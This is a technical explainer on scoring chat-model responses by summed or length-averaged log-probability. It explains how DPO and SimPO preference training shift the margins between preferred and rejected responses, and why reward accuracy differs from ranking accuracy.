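# Measuring what a preference-trained language model prefers by sequence log-probability

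## Log-probabilities and preference training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually use it to generate new text, but they can also compute the probability it assigns to a finished response. In preference training, a stage in making chat models, developers adjust the model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one judged better than the other. This changes the probabilities of both responses, and researchers often measure the effect by comparing the two before and after training. They work with the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, because the probabilities are extremely small.

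When the log-probabilities of two responses change, the model often still prefers the same one. The better response can gain on the worse one without overtaking it, and it can gain even while its own probability falls. To say what has changed, one needs to know where the two log-probabilities come from and which part of them training affects.

### How a model scores a response

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

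$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,y_t})}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(z_{t,v})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the response token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before it, $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\theta$ are the model's weights. The scoring procedure in *JET* (2026) uses this ratio with the full vocabulary in the denominator. It omits adjustments that software often makes during generation, such as rescaling the logits by a temperature or discarding unlikely tokens.

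The chain rule of probability extends this to a whole response. The probability of the response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Its log-probabilities are -0.69, -1.61 and -2.30, which add up to a summed score of -4.61. Dividing by three gives an average score of -1.54. The average score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the form in which *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, defines the likelihood of an answer. Summed and average scores can put two responses of different lengths in opposite orders.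 With natural logarithms, as in *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Scores are never above zero, and a score nearer zero means a more probable text.

Researchers feed the prompt and the fixed response into the model together and read off the probability of each response token, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. This procedure is called teacher forcing, a term that *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) traces to work by Jordan in 1986 and by Williams and Zipser in 1989. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a causal mask hides all later tokens from each position, so the output at each position predicts the next token using only the text up to that point. A single pass through the model therefore yields every term of the sum.

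During generation, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. Under teacher forcing, the input is always the supplied text, even if it includes a prefix the model would hardly ever write. For example, if the first token of a 20-token response has probability 0.001 and each of the others has probability 0.9, the average log-probability per token is about -0.45, equivalent to a geometric mean token probability of 0.64. A model sampling freely would still start that way only about once in a thousand attempts.

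### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label showing which response is better. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source training tool, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the preferred ending and "green" as the rejected one. Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that most datasets at that time relied on a single rater or published only the majority verdict, so users could not tell a close decision from a unanimous one.

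The judge need not be human either. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, a strong model labels most modern preference data. For Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, the developers relied on the gap in quality between the models that wrote the two responses. In Lambert's example, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response, so "preferred" means little more than that the larger model wrote it.

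Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which developers raise the log-probability of each token in good responses under teacher forcing. This does not teach the model which responses are worse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on only the preferred responses from preference data, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher did not rise significantly. Developers commonly keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, which marks the starting point of preference training.

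Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then proceeds in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to give each response a number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the second step the language model generates responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to maximise

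$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a comparison of log-probabilities. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows this in code, which samples text from the model in training, scores it under both models and subtracts one log-probability from the other. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

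By 2026 many training recipes for reasoning and tool use had dropped this penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert reports that in one recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set $\beta$ to zero. Researchers can still compare a model trained without the penalty to its starting point, but the objective doesn't keep the model close to it.

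### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above, whose best possible solution for a given reward $r$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

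The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and asked which weights make the recorded preferences most probable. The result is the DPO loss, which training minimises:

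$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The target $y^+$ is the response that training should favour, and the alternative $y^-$ is the other response in the pair. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The gain $g(y)$ is the log-probability of a response $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. This is the change in the response's log-probability, in nats, since training began.

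The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly a relative gain for the target affects the loss. Lambert explains that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference and a small one lets it move far away, while Hugging Face describes $\beta$ as controlling the strength of the preference signal. These descriptions are compatible because, with a large $\beta$, a modest relative gain already brings the loss close to zero, leaving little pressure to increase the gain further. Reducing the loss on one pair to 0.1 takes a relative gain of about 22.5 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4.5 nats when $\beta$ is 0.5.

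Regrouping the terms, as Chen and colleagues do, makes it easier to see what the loss measures. Call the target's score minus the alternative's score, under one model, the margin. For a single pair the loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $m_\theta$ is the margin under the model in training and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the margin under the reference model, both in summed scores. At the start the two models are identical, the difference is zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, however well or badly the reference model ordered it. From then on only the change in the margin matters. The gradient raises the target's log-probability and lowers the alternative's, with more weight on pairs where the change has so far gone the wrong way.

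DPO made preference training practical for groups without the resources to run reinforcement learning, and developers still use it to train open models. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as examples from the second half of 2025, though the LFM2 team used a version with length-normalized scores. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach higher performance.

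### Margin, ranking and preference rate

Consider one pair with these average scores, in nats per token:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | -1.40 | -1.60 | -0.20 |
| Alternative | -1.10 | -1.45 | -0.35 |
| Margin | -0.30 | -0.15 | +0.15 |

Both responses became less probable, but the alternative's log-probability fell more, so the margin rose from -0.30 to -0.15, a margin shift of +0.15. The sign of the margin gives the ranking, meaning which response scores higher. The margin is still negative, so the alternative still scores higher. A pair whose ranking changes is called a flip, and this pair would have needed a margin shift of more than +0.30 to become one.

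Suppose both responses are 20 tokens long and the model before training is the reference model. The summed margin then goes from -6 to -3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.554, although the target is still only one-twentieth as probable as the alternative, up from one four-hundredth before training.

The preference rate is the share of pairs in which the target scores higher than the alternative. Researchers call it ranking accuracy when the target is the response that people preferred. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the target gained more log-probability over the reference model than the alternative did. The pair in the table counts as a success for reward accuracy but a failure for ranking accuracy. Hugging Face's training tool logs reward accuracy as "rewards/accuracies", which is easy to mistake for ranking accuracy. The two measures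 can differ widely. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average score in only about half of the training pairs.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, computed both the rate and the mean margin for Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of labelled preference pairs. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave the preferred response the higher average score in 72.6% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.1%. The mean margin rose from 0.20 to 0.35 nats per token. The tuned model agreed with the labels on a net 227 more pairs, but a larger number may have flipped in both directions. Li also stresses that the rate describes the combination of a model, a scoring rule and a set of pairs. On RewardBench, the models tended to agree with the labels more on code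 than on refusals and safety.

### What "prefers" can mean

So far, "prefers" has meant only that a model gives one fixed text a higher score than another. Li warns against reading more into it. A response can score well because its wording is common, its format typical or its length favorable, without being more useful or more correct.

One might instead mean that the model writes the response more often. The two senses are linked for exact texts, because sampling without adjustments produces each response with the probability given by its summed score. But at a length of 20 tokens, the target in the table would appear after training only about once in 80 trillion samples, and the alternative about once in 4 trillion. In practice the model writes other texts, whose scores nobody has compared. Researchers therefore study what a model writes by sampling responses and having a judge assess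 them. They commonly report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's text to another's. Chen and colleagues note that a model could in principle become an excellent classifier of preference pairs and still generate poor text.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 16 models that process both images and text scored fixed answers and what they wrote freely. Each model saw an image, a question and a chain of reasoning that it had produced earlier about a different image, which supported a different answer. Deleting the evidence from the old reasoning moved the margin between the two answers towards the correct one by an average of 2.07 nats per token, and raised the share of freely written responses that gave the correct answer by 45 percentage points. The two measures agreed on the direction, but the share of responses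 that matched neither answer also rose, from 8.35% to 26.5%, which the margin cannot show because it compares only two fixed answers.

A researcher can also put both responses into the prompt and ask the model which is better. The reply may be no more than "A" or "B". The probability of the label "A" after this question is a different quantity from the probability of response A after the original prompt, and training can change one without changing the other. For this reason, *JET* scores the answer's own text rather than an arbitrary option label. *HEAD-QA v2* has models generate their choice of answer in some tests and compares the probabilities of the answer texts in another.

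## Scoring a whole response by sum or by average

Researchers who score the answer's own text, as *JET* does, still have to decide which tokens to count, whether to include the end-of-response token, and whether to divide the total by the response's length. Any of these choices can reverse the ranking of a pair of responses.

### From prompt to score

Chat models learn to reply inside a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without the template, the model scores the response as a continuation of plain text, which may be quite different from scoring it as a reply. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, therefore put each conversation into the model's own template before appending and scoring the fixed candidates. Small details at the boundary between prompt and response can also matter.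 Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, cite 2025 work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was a separate token or part of the answer letter's token.

The next step is to mask the prompt, so that only response tokens enter the score. An unmasked prompt doesn't affect the margin between two summed scores, because it adds the same amount to both, but it can reverse the ranking when the scores are averages. For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens at -2.0 nats each, and the two responses have 20 tokens at -0.8 and 60 tokens at -1.0. Over response tokens alone, the short response has both the higher sum and the higher average. Averaging over prompt and response together gives the short response -1.80 and the long one -1.63, because the long response dilutes the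 improbable prompt more. Software that scores several texts at once also adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and these need masking as well. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025), a variant of DPO, sets the log-probability of every masked token to zero and leaves those tokens out of the count that divides the sum.

A model ends its reply by producing a special end token, and researchers differ on whether to score it. Suppose a model answering a question starts with "2" with probability 0.5, then stops with probability 0.1 or continues with "0" with probability 0.6. Without the end token, "2" scores 0.5 and "20" scores 0.3, although the model rarely gives 2 as its whole answer. With it, "2" drops to 0.05, while "20" keeps nearly all of its 0.3 as long as the model reliably stops there. In general, a sum without the end token can never rank a text below its continuation. *Prompt framing governs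 LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a single-digit answer only when the next token ends the sequence. Shkolnikov scores the ending so that each candidate counts as a complete response rather than the opening of a longer one.

One reason to leave out the end token is that a length limit may have cut off one response and not the other, so only one has a real ending. *InSPO* allows dropping the token in such cases. *JET* omits end-of-turn tokens altogether. The choice affects short responses most. An end token at -2.0 nats lowers the average of a 5-token response from -1.0 to -1.17, but that of a 200-token response only to about -1.005.

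### Length and the two scores

Consider a 20-token response at -1.0 per token and a 60-token response at -0.8:

| | Tokens | Average score | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short response | 20 | -1.0 | -20 |
| Long response | 60 | -0.8 | -48 |

The short response's sum is 28 nats higher, which makes that exact text about 1.4 trillion times as probable, but the long response's average is 0.2 nats per token higher. Both results are correct. The summed score has a length bias because every additional token lowers it, however predictable the token is. At -0.8 nats per token, any response of more than 25 tokens has a lower sum than the short one.

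Length also affects how the margin changes during training. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a 20-token response gains 2 nats and a 60-token response gains 6. The summed margin shifts by 4 nats towards the longer response, while the average margin does not change. The DPO loss uses summed scores, so it would fall if the longer response were the preferred one, even though the gain per token was the same in both responses.

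One compromise between the sum and the average is a length penalty that Google researchers devised for machine translation. It divides the sum by $((5+n)/6)^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, which corrects for length less than averaging does. Cook and Song (2026) tried it on text classification in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*. In the example above, it gives -8.5 for the short response and -11.5 for the long one, so the short response still scores higher.

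### The dispute over the average

In 2024 Meng and colleagues built a training method, SimPO, on the average score. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The first two terms together equal $\beta$ times the margin in average scores. The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, which sets how far the target response should lead. Meng and colleagues found that values of $\beta$ from 2.0 to 2.5 and of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 generally worked well. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the loss on a pair is below $\log 2$ only when the target leads by more than 0.5 nats per token.

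SimPO has no reference model, so its loss, unlike DPO's, depends on the margin rather than the margin shift. The average margin for the pair in the previous section rose from -0.30 to -0.15. At the settings just given, the SimPO loss for that pair would fall from 1.78 to 1.54, which is high because the alternative still scores higher.

Meng and colleagues gave two reasons for using the average. First, they argued that summed scores create a length bias. When the preferred response is longer, training on sums has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to score it higher. Second, they argued that the average approximates the quantity that guides generation. They noted that it is commonly used in multiple-choice tests and in beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the best-scoring ones.

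Meng and colleagues' experiments support the first reason well. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO and compared its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. The model's win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, was 21.5%. Without the division by length, it was 11.9%, below the 15.1% of a DPO-trained model, and the output degenerated into long, repetitive text. They also measured the rank correlation between average score and response length on held-out data, which was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO also uses sums, but they suggest that subtracting the reference model's score offsets some of the length bias.

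The second reason is weaker. Chen and colleagues, also in 2024, accepted that length can deflate the summed score of a preferred response, but warned that a ranking by averages may mean little in practice because it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. In their results, four released models ranked the preferred response higher in 53% to 54% of pairs by average, but in only 40% to 42% by sum.

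Chen and colleagues have the better argument for ordinary sampling, because the summed score gives the probability of producing a response. The geometric means that correspond to average scores don't add up to one over all possible responses, as probabilities must. In the table above they are 0.37 and 0.45, so a third response with a similar score would take the total past one. The claim does hold for beam search when it uses the average to choose among finished texts. SimPO's win rates show that the average is a good training signal, but not that it describes what the model will write.

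Later work does not clearly favor SimPO's recipe, which scored slightly below DPO in another group's tests. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) keeps the reference model but divides each response's gain over it by the number of tokens, counting the end token if it was scored. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.62% on AlpacaEval, against 16.39% for DPO and 15.30% for SimPO. The method also uses how strongly raters preferred one response and learns a separate scale for each prompt, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from dividing by length.

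### Tokens, characters and bytes

A response's summed log-probability can be divided by its length in tokens or in characters, and the two methods can rank responses differently even when the token counts match. Suppose two responses each have 20 tokens. The first has 100 characters and a sum of -20, and the second has 80 characters and a sum of -18. The second scores higher per token (-0.90 against -1.00), but the first scores higher per character (-0.200 against -0.225). This can happen because longer words and common phrases have more characters per token.

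Sood and Savelka measured the effect on five multiple-choice benchmarks in 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on correct answers only, scored every candidate answer in three ways, and took the highest-scoring candidate as the model's choice. The 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in these percentages of questions:

| Benchmark | Sum | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for everyday scenes) | 61.65 | 78.08 | 80.15 |
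| PIQA (solutions to practical tasks) | 81.45 | 82.32 | 82.05 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 64.64 | 68.50 | 68.84 |
| SciQ (science) | 94.50 | 94.70 | 95.80 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) | 72.78 | 72.21 | not tested |

On HellaSwag, scoring by sum and by token average must have given different answers to at least 1,650 of the 10,042 questions. Scoring by token average and by character average must have given different answers to at least 208. The two averages give similar results on the other benchmarks. They differ by a net five questions on PIQA and four on ARC-Challenge, which is too few to prefer either. On WinoGrande, the candidates are the same sentence with one of two short options filled in, so their lengths hardly differ and the choice of score makes little difference.

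No rule was best in every case. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the token average beat the character average on ARC-Challenge, 44.21% to 42.75%, and the plain sum did best on PIQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) accordingly varies the rule by task. It uses the raw sum for BLiMP, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and divides the sum by the number of characters for HellaSwag and PIQA. For ARC-Challenge, it subtracts the answer's score after the bare prompt "Answer:" to correct for answers that are probable regardless of the question.

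Accuracy on benchmarks like HellaSwag is not much of a guide to which scoring rule suits chat responses. Those benchmarks have correct answers to check a rule against, but preference pairs have only raters' labels, and a rule may match the labels more often because raters liked longer responses.

Per-token averages are hard to compare across model families because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same response may be 50 tokens for one model and 60 for another, so the averages are in different units. *TokEval* (2026) divides by the number of bytes in the original text, which is the same for every model. It uses the original because encoding a text into tokens and decoding it again can change some characters, and therefore the byte count. Dividing by bytes is not necessarily better in training. In *SimCT* (2026), a Gemma-2 model learned from the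 token probabilities of a Qwen2.5 model. Its average benchmark score was 32.8 with division by tokens, 32.2 with division by bytes, and 32.0 with no division. These differences are small and come from one pair of models.

### What an average hides

An average weights every token equally, but most tokens in a long response are nearly determined by the ones before them. Suppose two 300-token responses differ only in three one-token words, each with a log-probability 2 nats lower in the second response, and the remaining tokens score the same. The summed margin is 6 nats, a factor of about 400 in probability, but the average margin is only 0.02 nats per token, which looks negligible. Adding 100 highly predictable tokens to the second response can then raise its average above that of the first, even though the three words are unchanged.

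Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found this kind of dilution in real data. Developers often pick training examples by the average score a model gives their tokens. Wang and colleagues generated 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, scored them with a Qwen3 base model, and kept the five with the highest averages for each problem. The selected solutions consistently had longer reasoning steps. The first token of a step is often improbable, because the reasoning could continue in several ways, and the tokens after it are easier to predict. In one 8-token step beginning "But again", the first token scored -6.69 and the average was -2.15. In a 67-token step with the same opening, the first token scored -5.48 and the average was -0.41. Models trained on a selection that left the first token of each step out of the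 average were about 6.3% more accurate, on average, than models trained on a selection made by averaging step by step.

Averages can also favour longer responses because later tokens may have higher log-probabilities. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that in generated text, log-probabilities rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. Suppose the 20-token and 60-token responses above both have log-probabilities of -1.0 per token for their first 20 tokens, and the longer one then improves at this rate. Its average would be about -0.8, so its entire lead of 0.2 could come from being longer.

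The same overcorrection occurs within single words. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that the tokenizer splits into two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training, the average log-probability always favoured the two-token singular, even when the sentence required the plural. The second token of a word is usually easy to predict from the first, so it raises the average while adding little information.

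When all the candidates are known in advance, researchers can score just the tokens that decide between them. Cook and Song arranged the possible labels of a text in a tree and scored only the tokens where the labels branch. After "very", for example, the model must choose between "positive" and "negative", but a token with no alternative does not help distinguish the labels. They tested nine models on five datasets. When the answer was in JSON, a structured data format, accuracy was 71.3% with the sum, 68.1% with the average over all tokens, and 71.5% with the average over branching points. In plain text all three rules gave 72.3%, so including the tokens with no alternative reduced accuracy only in JSON.

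Chat responses have no such tree. Two free-form answers usually diverge within a few words, and from then on the model scores the tokens in each answer given different preceding text. Researchers can still check the individual token scores to see whether a margin comes from a few places or builds up over the whole response.

### Choosing a score

The sum suits questions about the exact text, such as how likely a model is to reproduce a fixed refusal word for word, or which of several short, complete answers it would give. It is also the right quantity for checking what the DPO loss has done. However, the sum will almost always be higher for a two-sentence answer than for a five-paragraph one.

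The average log-probability per token suits comparisons of how predictable the wording is when response lengths vary widely. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model favours an answer, dividing by length to reduce bias towards shorter or longer answers. For the reasons above, the average can instead bias the comparison towards long responses.

The sum and the average can both be computed from the same token scores. If they rank a pair the same way, so do Google's penalty and every rule that divides the sum by the length raised to a power between zero and one. If they disagree, the ranking depends on how length is treated, and anyone reporting a preference rate should also report how many such pairs it includes.

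When both responses in a pair have the same number of tokens, the sum and the average favor the same response, because dividing both sums by the same number changes the size of the margin but not its sign. Such pairs are the best choice when a researcher can write or select the pairs, particularly for tracking a preference through training, because a uniform rise or fall in token scores would change the summed margin if the lengths differed. However, preferred responses tend to be longer in many datasets, so keeping only equal-length pairs may discard much of the data and leave an unusual subset. Pairs that are equal in length under one tokenizer may also be unequal under another, and their wording can still differ.

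## When a larger margin changes the ranking

Under any scoring rule, the margin after training is the margin before it plus the margin shift $s$, so training corrects a wrongly ranked pair only if the shift is larger than the size of the old error. A correctly ranked pair stays correct unless its margin falls by more than its lead. The table follows five invented pairs, in summed scores, with the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$:

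| Pair | Margin before | Shift | Margin after | DPO loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +5 | +17 | 0.474 |
| B | +3 | +8 | +11 | 0.371 |
| C | -2 | +5 | +3 | 0.474 |
| D | -15 | +9 | -6 | 0.341 |
| E | -60 | +20 | -40 | 0.127 |

Training shifted every margin in the target's favour, by 9.4 nats on average. Only pair C's ranking flipped, which raised the preference rate from 40% to 60%. Pair E's margin moved the most and its loss is the lowest, but of the five pairs it is still the furthest from ranking the target first.

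How many pairs flip depends on their old margins. A small shift corrects many pairs if many of the old margins are just below zero, but almost none if most of the wrong pairs have margins tens of nats below zero. The mean shift is therefore a poor guide to the number of flips. The change in the preference rate gives only the net number, because pairs that become wrong cancel pairs that become right.

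### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Every shift in the table is positive, so reward accuracy is 100%. It would still be 100% if every shift had been 0.01 nats and no pair had flipped. But a reward accuracy of 100% does guarantee that ranking accuracy has not fallen, because a positive shift cannot make a correctly ranked pair wrong.

The training tool from Hugging Face defines the reward of a response as $\beta$ times its gain over the reference model. It logs the average difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses as "rewards/margins", and this equals $\beta$ times the mean shift. For the five pairs it would be 0.94, although the mean margin after training is -3. Both logged figures leave out the reference margin, so a developer can't use them to tell how many pairs the model ranks correctly. The tool also logs the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected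 responses, but only as averages. To get the ranking accuracy, a developer has to keep the scores for each pair and count the pairs ranked correctly.

A model can also have a high ranking accuracy and a reward accuracy of zero. Suppose a reference model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and training has not begun. No target's log-probability has changed, so every pair ties, and by a strict comparison the reward accuracy is zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives half credit for ties, which would make it 50%.

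That paper treats DPO as a way to predict which response a rater will choose. The prediction compares how much the trained model has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference model, so reward accuracy is the right measure of how well it works. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample text from the trained model, not from the ratio between two models.

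Some comparisons mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), a system for producing video advertisements, used DPO to favour responses that had performed better commercially, and reports that average preference accuracy rose from 50.18% to 57.41%. The first figure is the starting model's ranking accuracy, computed from sequence likelihoods, and the second is the trained model's reward accuracy. If both rest on the same token scores, the trained model's own ranking accuracy could be as low as about 8%, if every pair whose margin shrank went from right to wrong, or as high as 100%, if every wrongly ranked pair became right.

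Comparisons between training methods can have the same problem. SimPO has no reference model, so its reward accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. DPO's reward accuracy is how often the log-probability margin in favor of the preferred response is larger than it was under the reference model. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO has a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, but the two accuracies measure different things.

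### How low the loss has to go

Chen and colleagues worked out how far the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the ranking is right. Let $c$ be the reference error, meaning the number of nats by which the reference model scores the alternative above the target. The reference margin is then $-c$, and the loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta + c)\big)$$

The ranking changes where the trained model's margin $m_\theta$ is zero, and there the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Since the loss falls steadily as the margin rises, the model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss is at or below that value (a tie counts as correct). The thresholds are:

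| Reference error $c$ (nats) | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.0067 |
| 50 | 0.474 | 0.0067 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 100 | 0.313 | 0.000045 | about $10^{-22}$ |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on a pair that the reference model ranks incorrectly by 10 nats must fall to less than half of its starting value of 0.693 before the ranking is corrected. If the pair is wrong by 50 nats, the loss must fall by 99%. For a pair that starts out correct, $c$ is negative and the threshold is above the starting loss. With a lead of 10 nats, the loss could rise to 1.313 before the ranking was lost. A low average loss over a dataset therefore doesn't show that the rankings are right, because it may come from pairs that were correct all along or from pairs like E that moved a long way and are still wrong.

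The required shift is $c$ nats in every column, even though the column for $\beta = 0.01$ looks easier. $\beta$ changes how hard training still pushes when the pair is close to flipping. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the weight of a pair in the gradient as $\sigma(-\beta s)$, apart from a constant factor. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, however large its reference error. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that was wrong by 10 nats still has a weight of 0.27 when its margin reaches zero. A pair that was wrong by 50 nats has a weight of 0.0067 at that point, about one seventy-fifth of its starting weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, the 50-nat pair would instead have a weight of 0.38.

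Cho, who worked on the paper with Chen, looked at the same difficulty through a simpler loss. In a blog post, Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, replaced the logistic function by a hinge, which is zero as soon as a condition holds:

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta\,(m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta)\big)$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\ m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta)$, where $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's margin and $m_\theta$ is the trained model's. This limiting loss is zero whenever the trained model's margin is at least as large as the reference model's, even if both models rank the pair wrongly by 10 nats. Since training starts from a copy of the reference model, the limiting loss is zero on every pair at the start, and the model learns nothing.

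At ordinary values of $\beta$, the logistic loss keeps rewarding further increases after the new margin passes the old one. The original DPO loss starts at 0.693, with half the maximum gradient weight, contrary to Cho's suggestion that it would start very close to zero and so produce very little learning. The hinge is still a good guide to what the loss rewards. It takes each pair's target from the reference model, and the target is negative for a misranked pair. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) likewise describes the reference term as a constant offset for each example, determined only by the reference model.

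Developers can weaken the offset by scaling down the reference margin. Chen and colleagues trained models with this margin multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2, mainly to compare ranking accuracy with win rates. At a factor of zero, $c$ disappears from the threshold, and the model correctly ranks every pair whose loss is 0.693 or less.

### What perfect training would do

The threshold says where a pair flips, but not whether training should take it that far. Chen and colleagues also derived the margin of a model that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the target, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum when the model's implied preference probability, $\sigma(\beta s)$, equals $\alpha$. Solving for the shift gives

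$$m^* = m_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With 70% of raters agreeing and $\beta$ at 0.1, the second term is $\log(0.7/0.3)/0.1$, or 8.47 nats. It depends on the raters and on $\beta$, but not on the reference margin, so perfect training moves a badly misranked pair exactly as far as a correctly ranked one:

| Raters preferring the target | Shift in summed margin, $\beta = 0.1$ | Per token, if both responses have 200 tokens |
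|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.05 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 8.47 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 13.86 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 45.95 | 0.23 |

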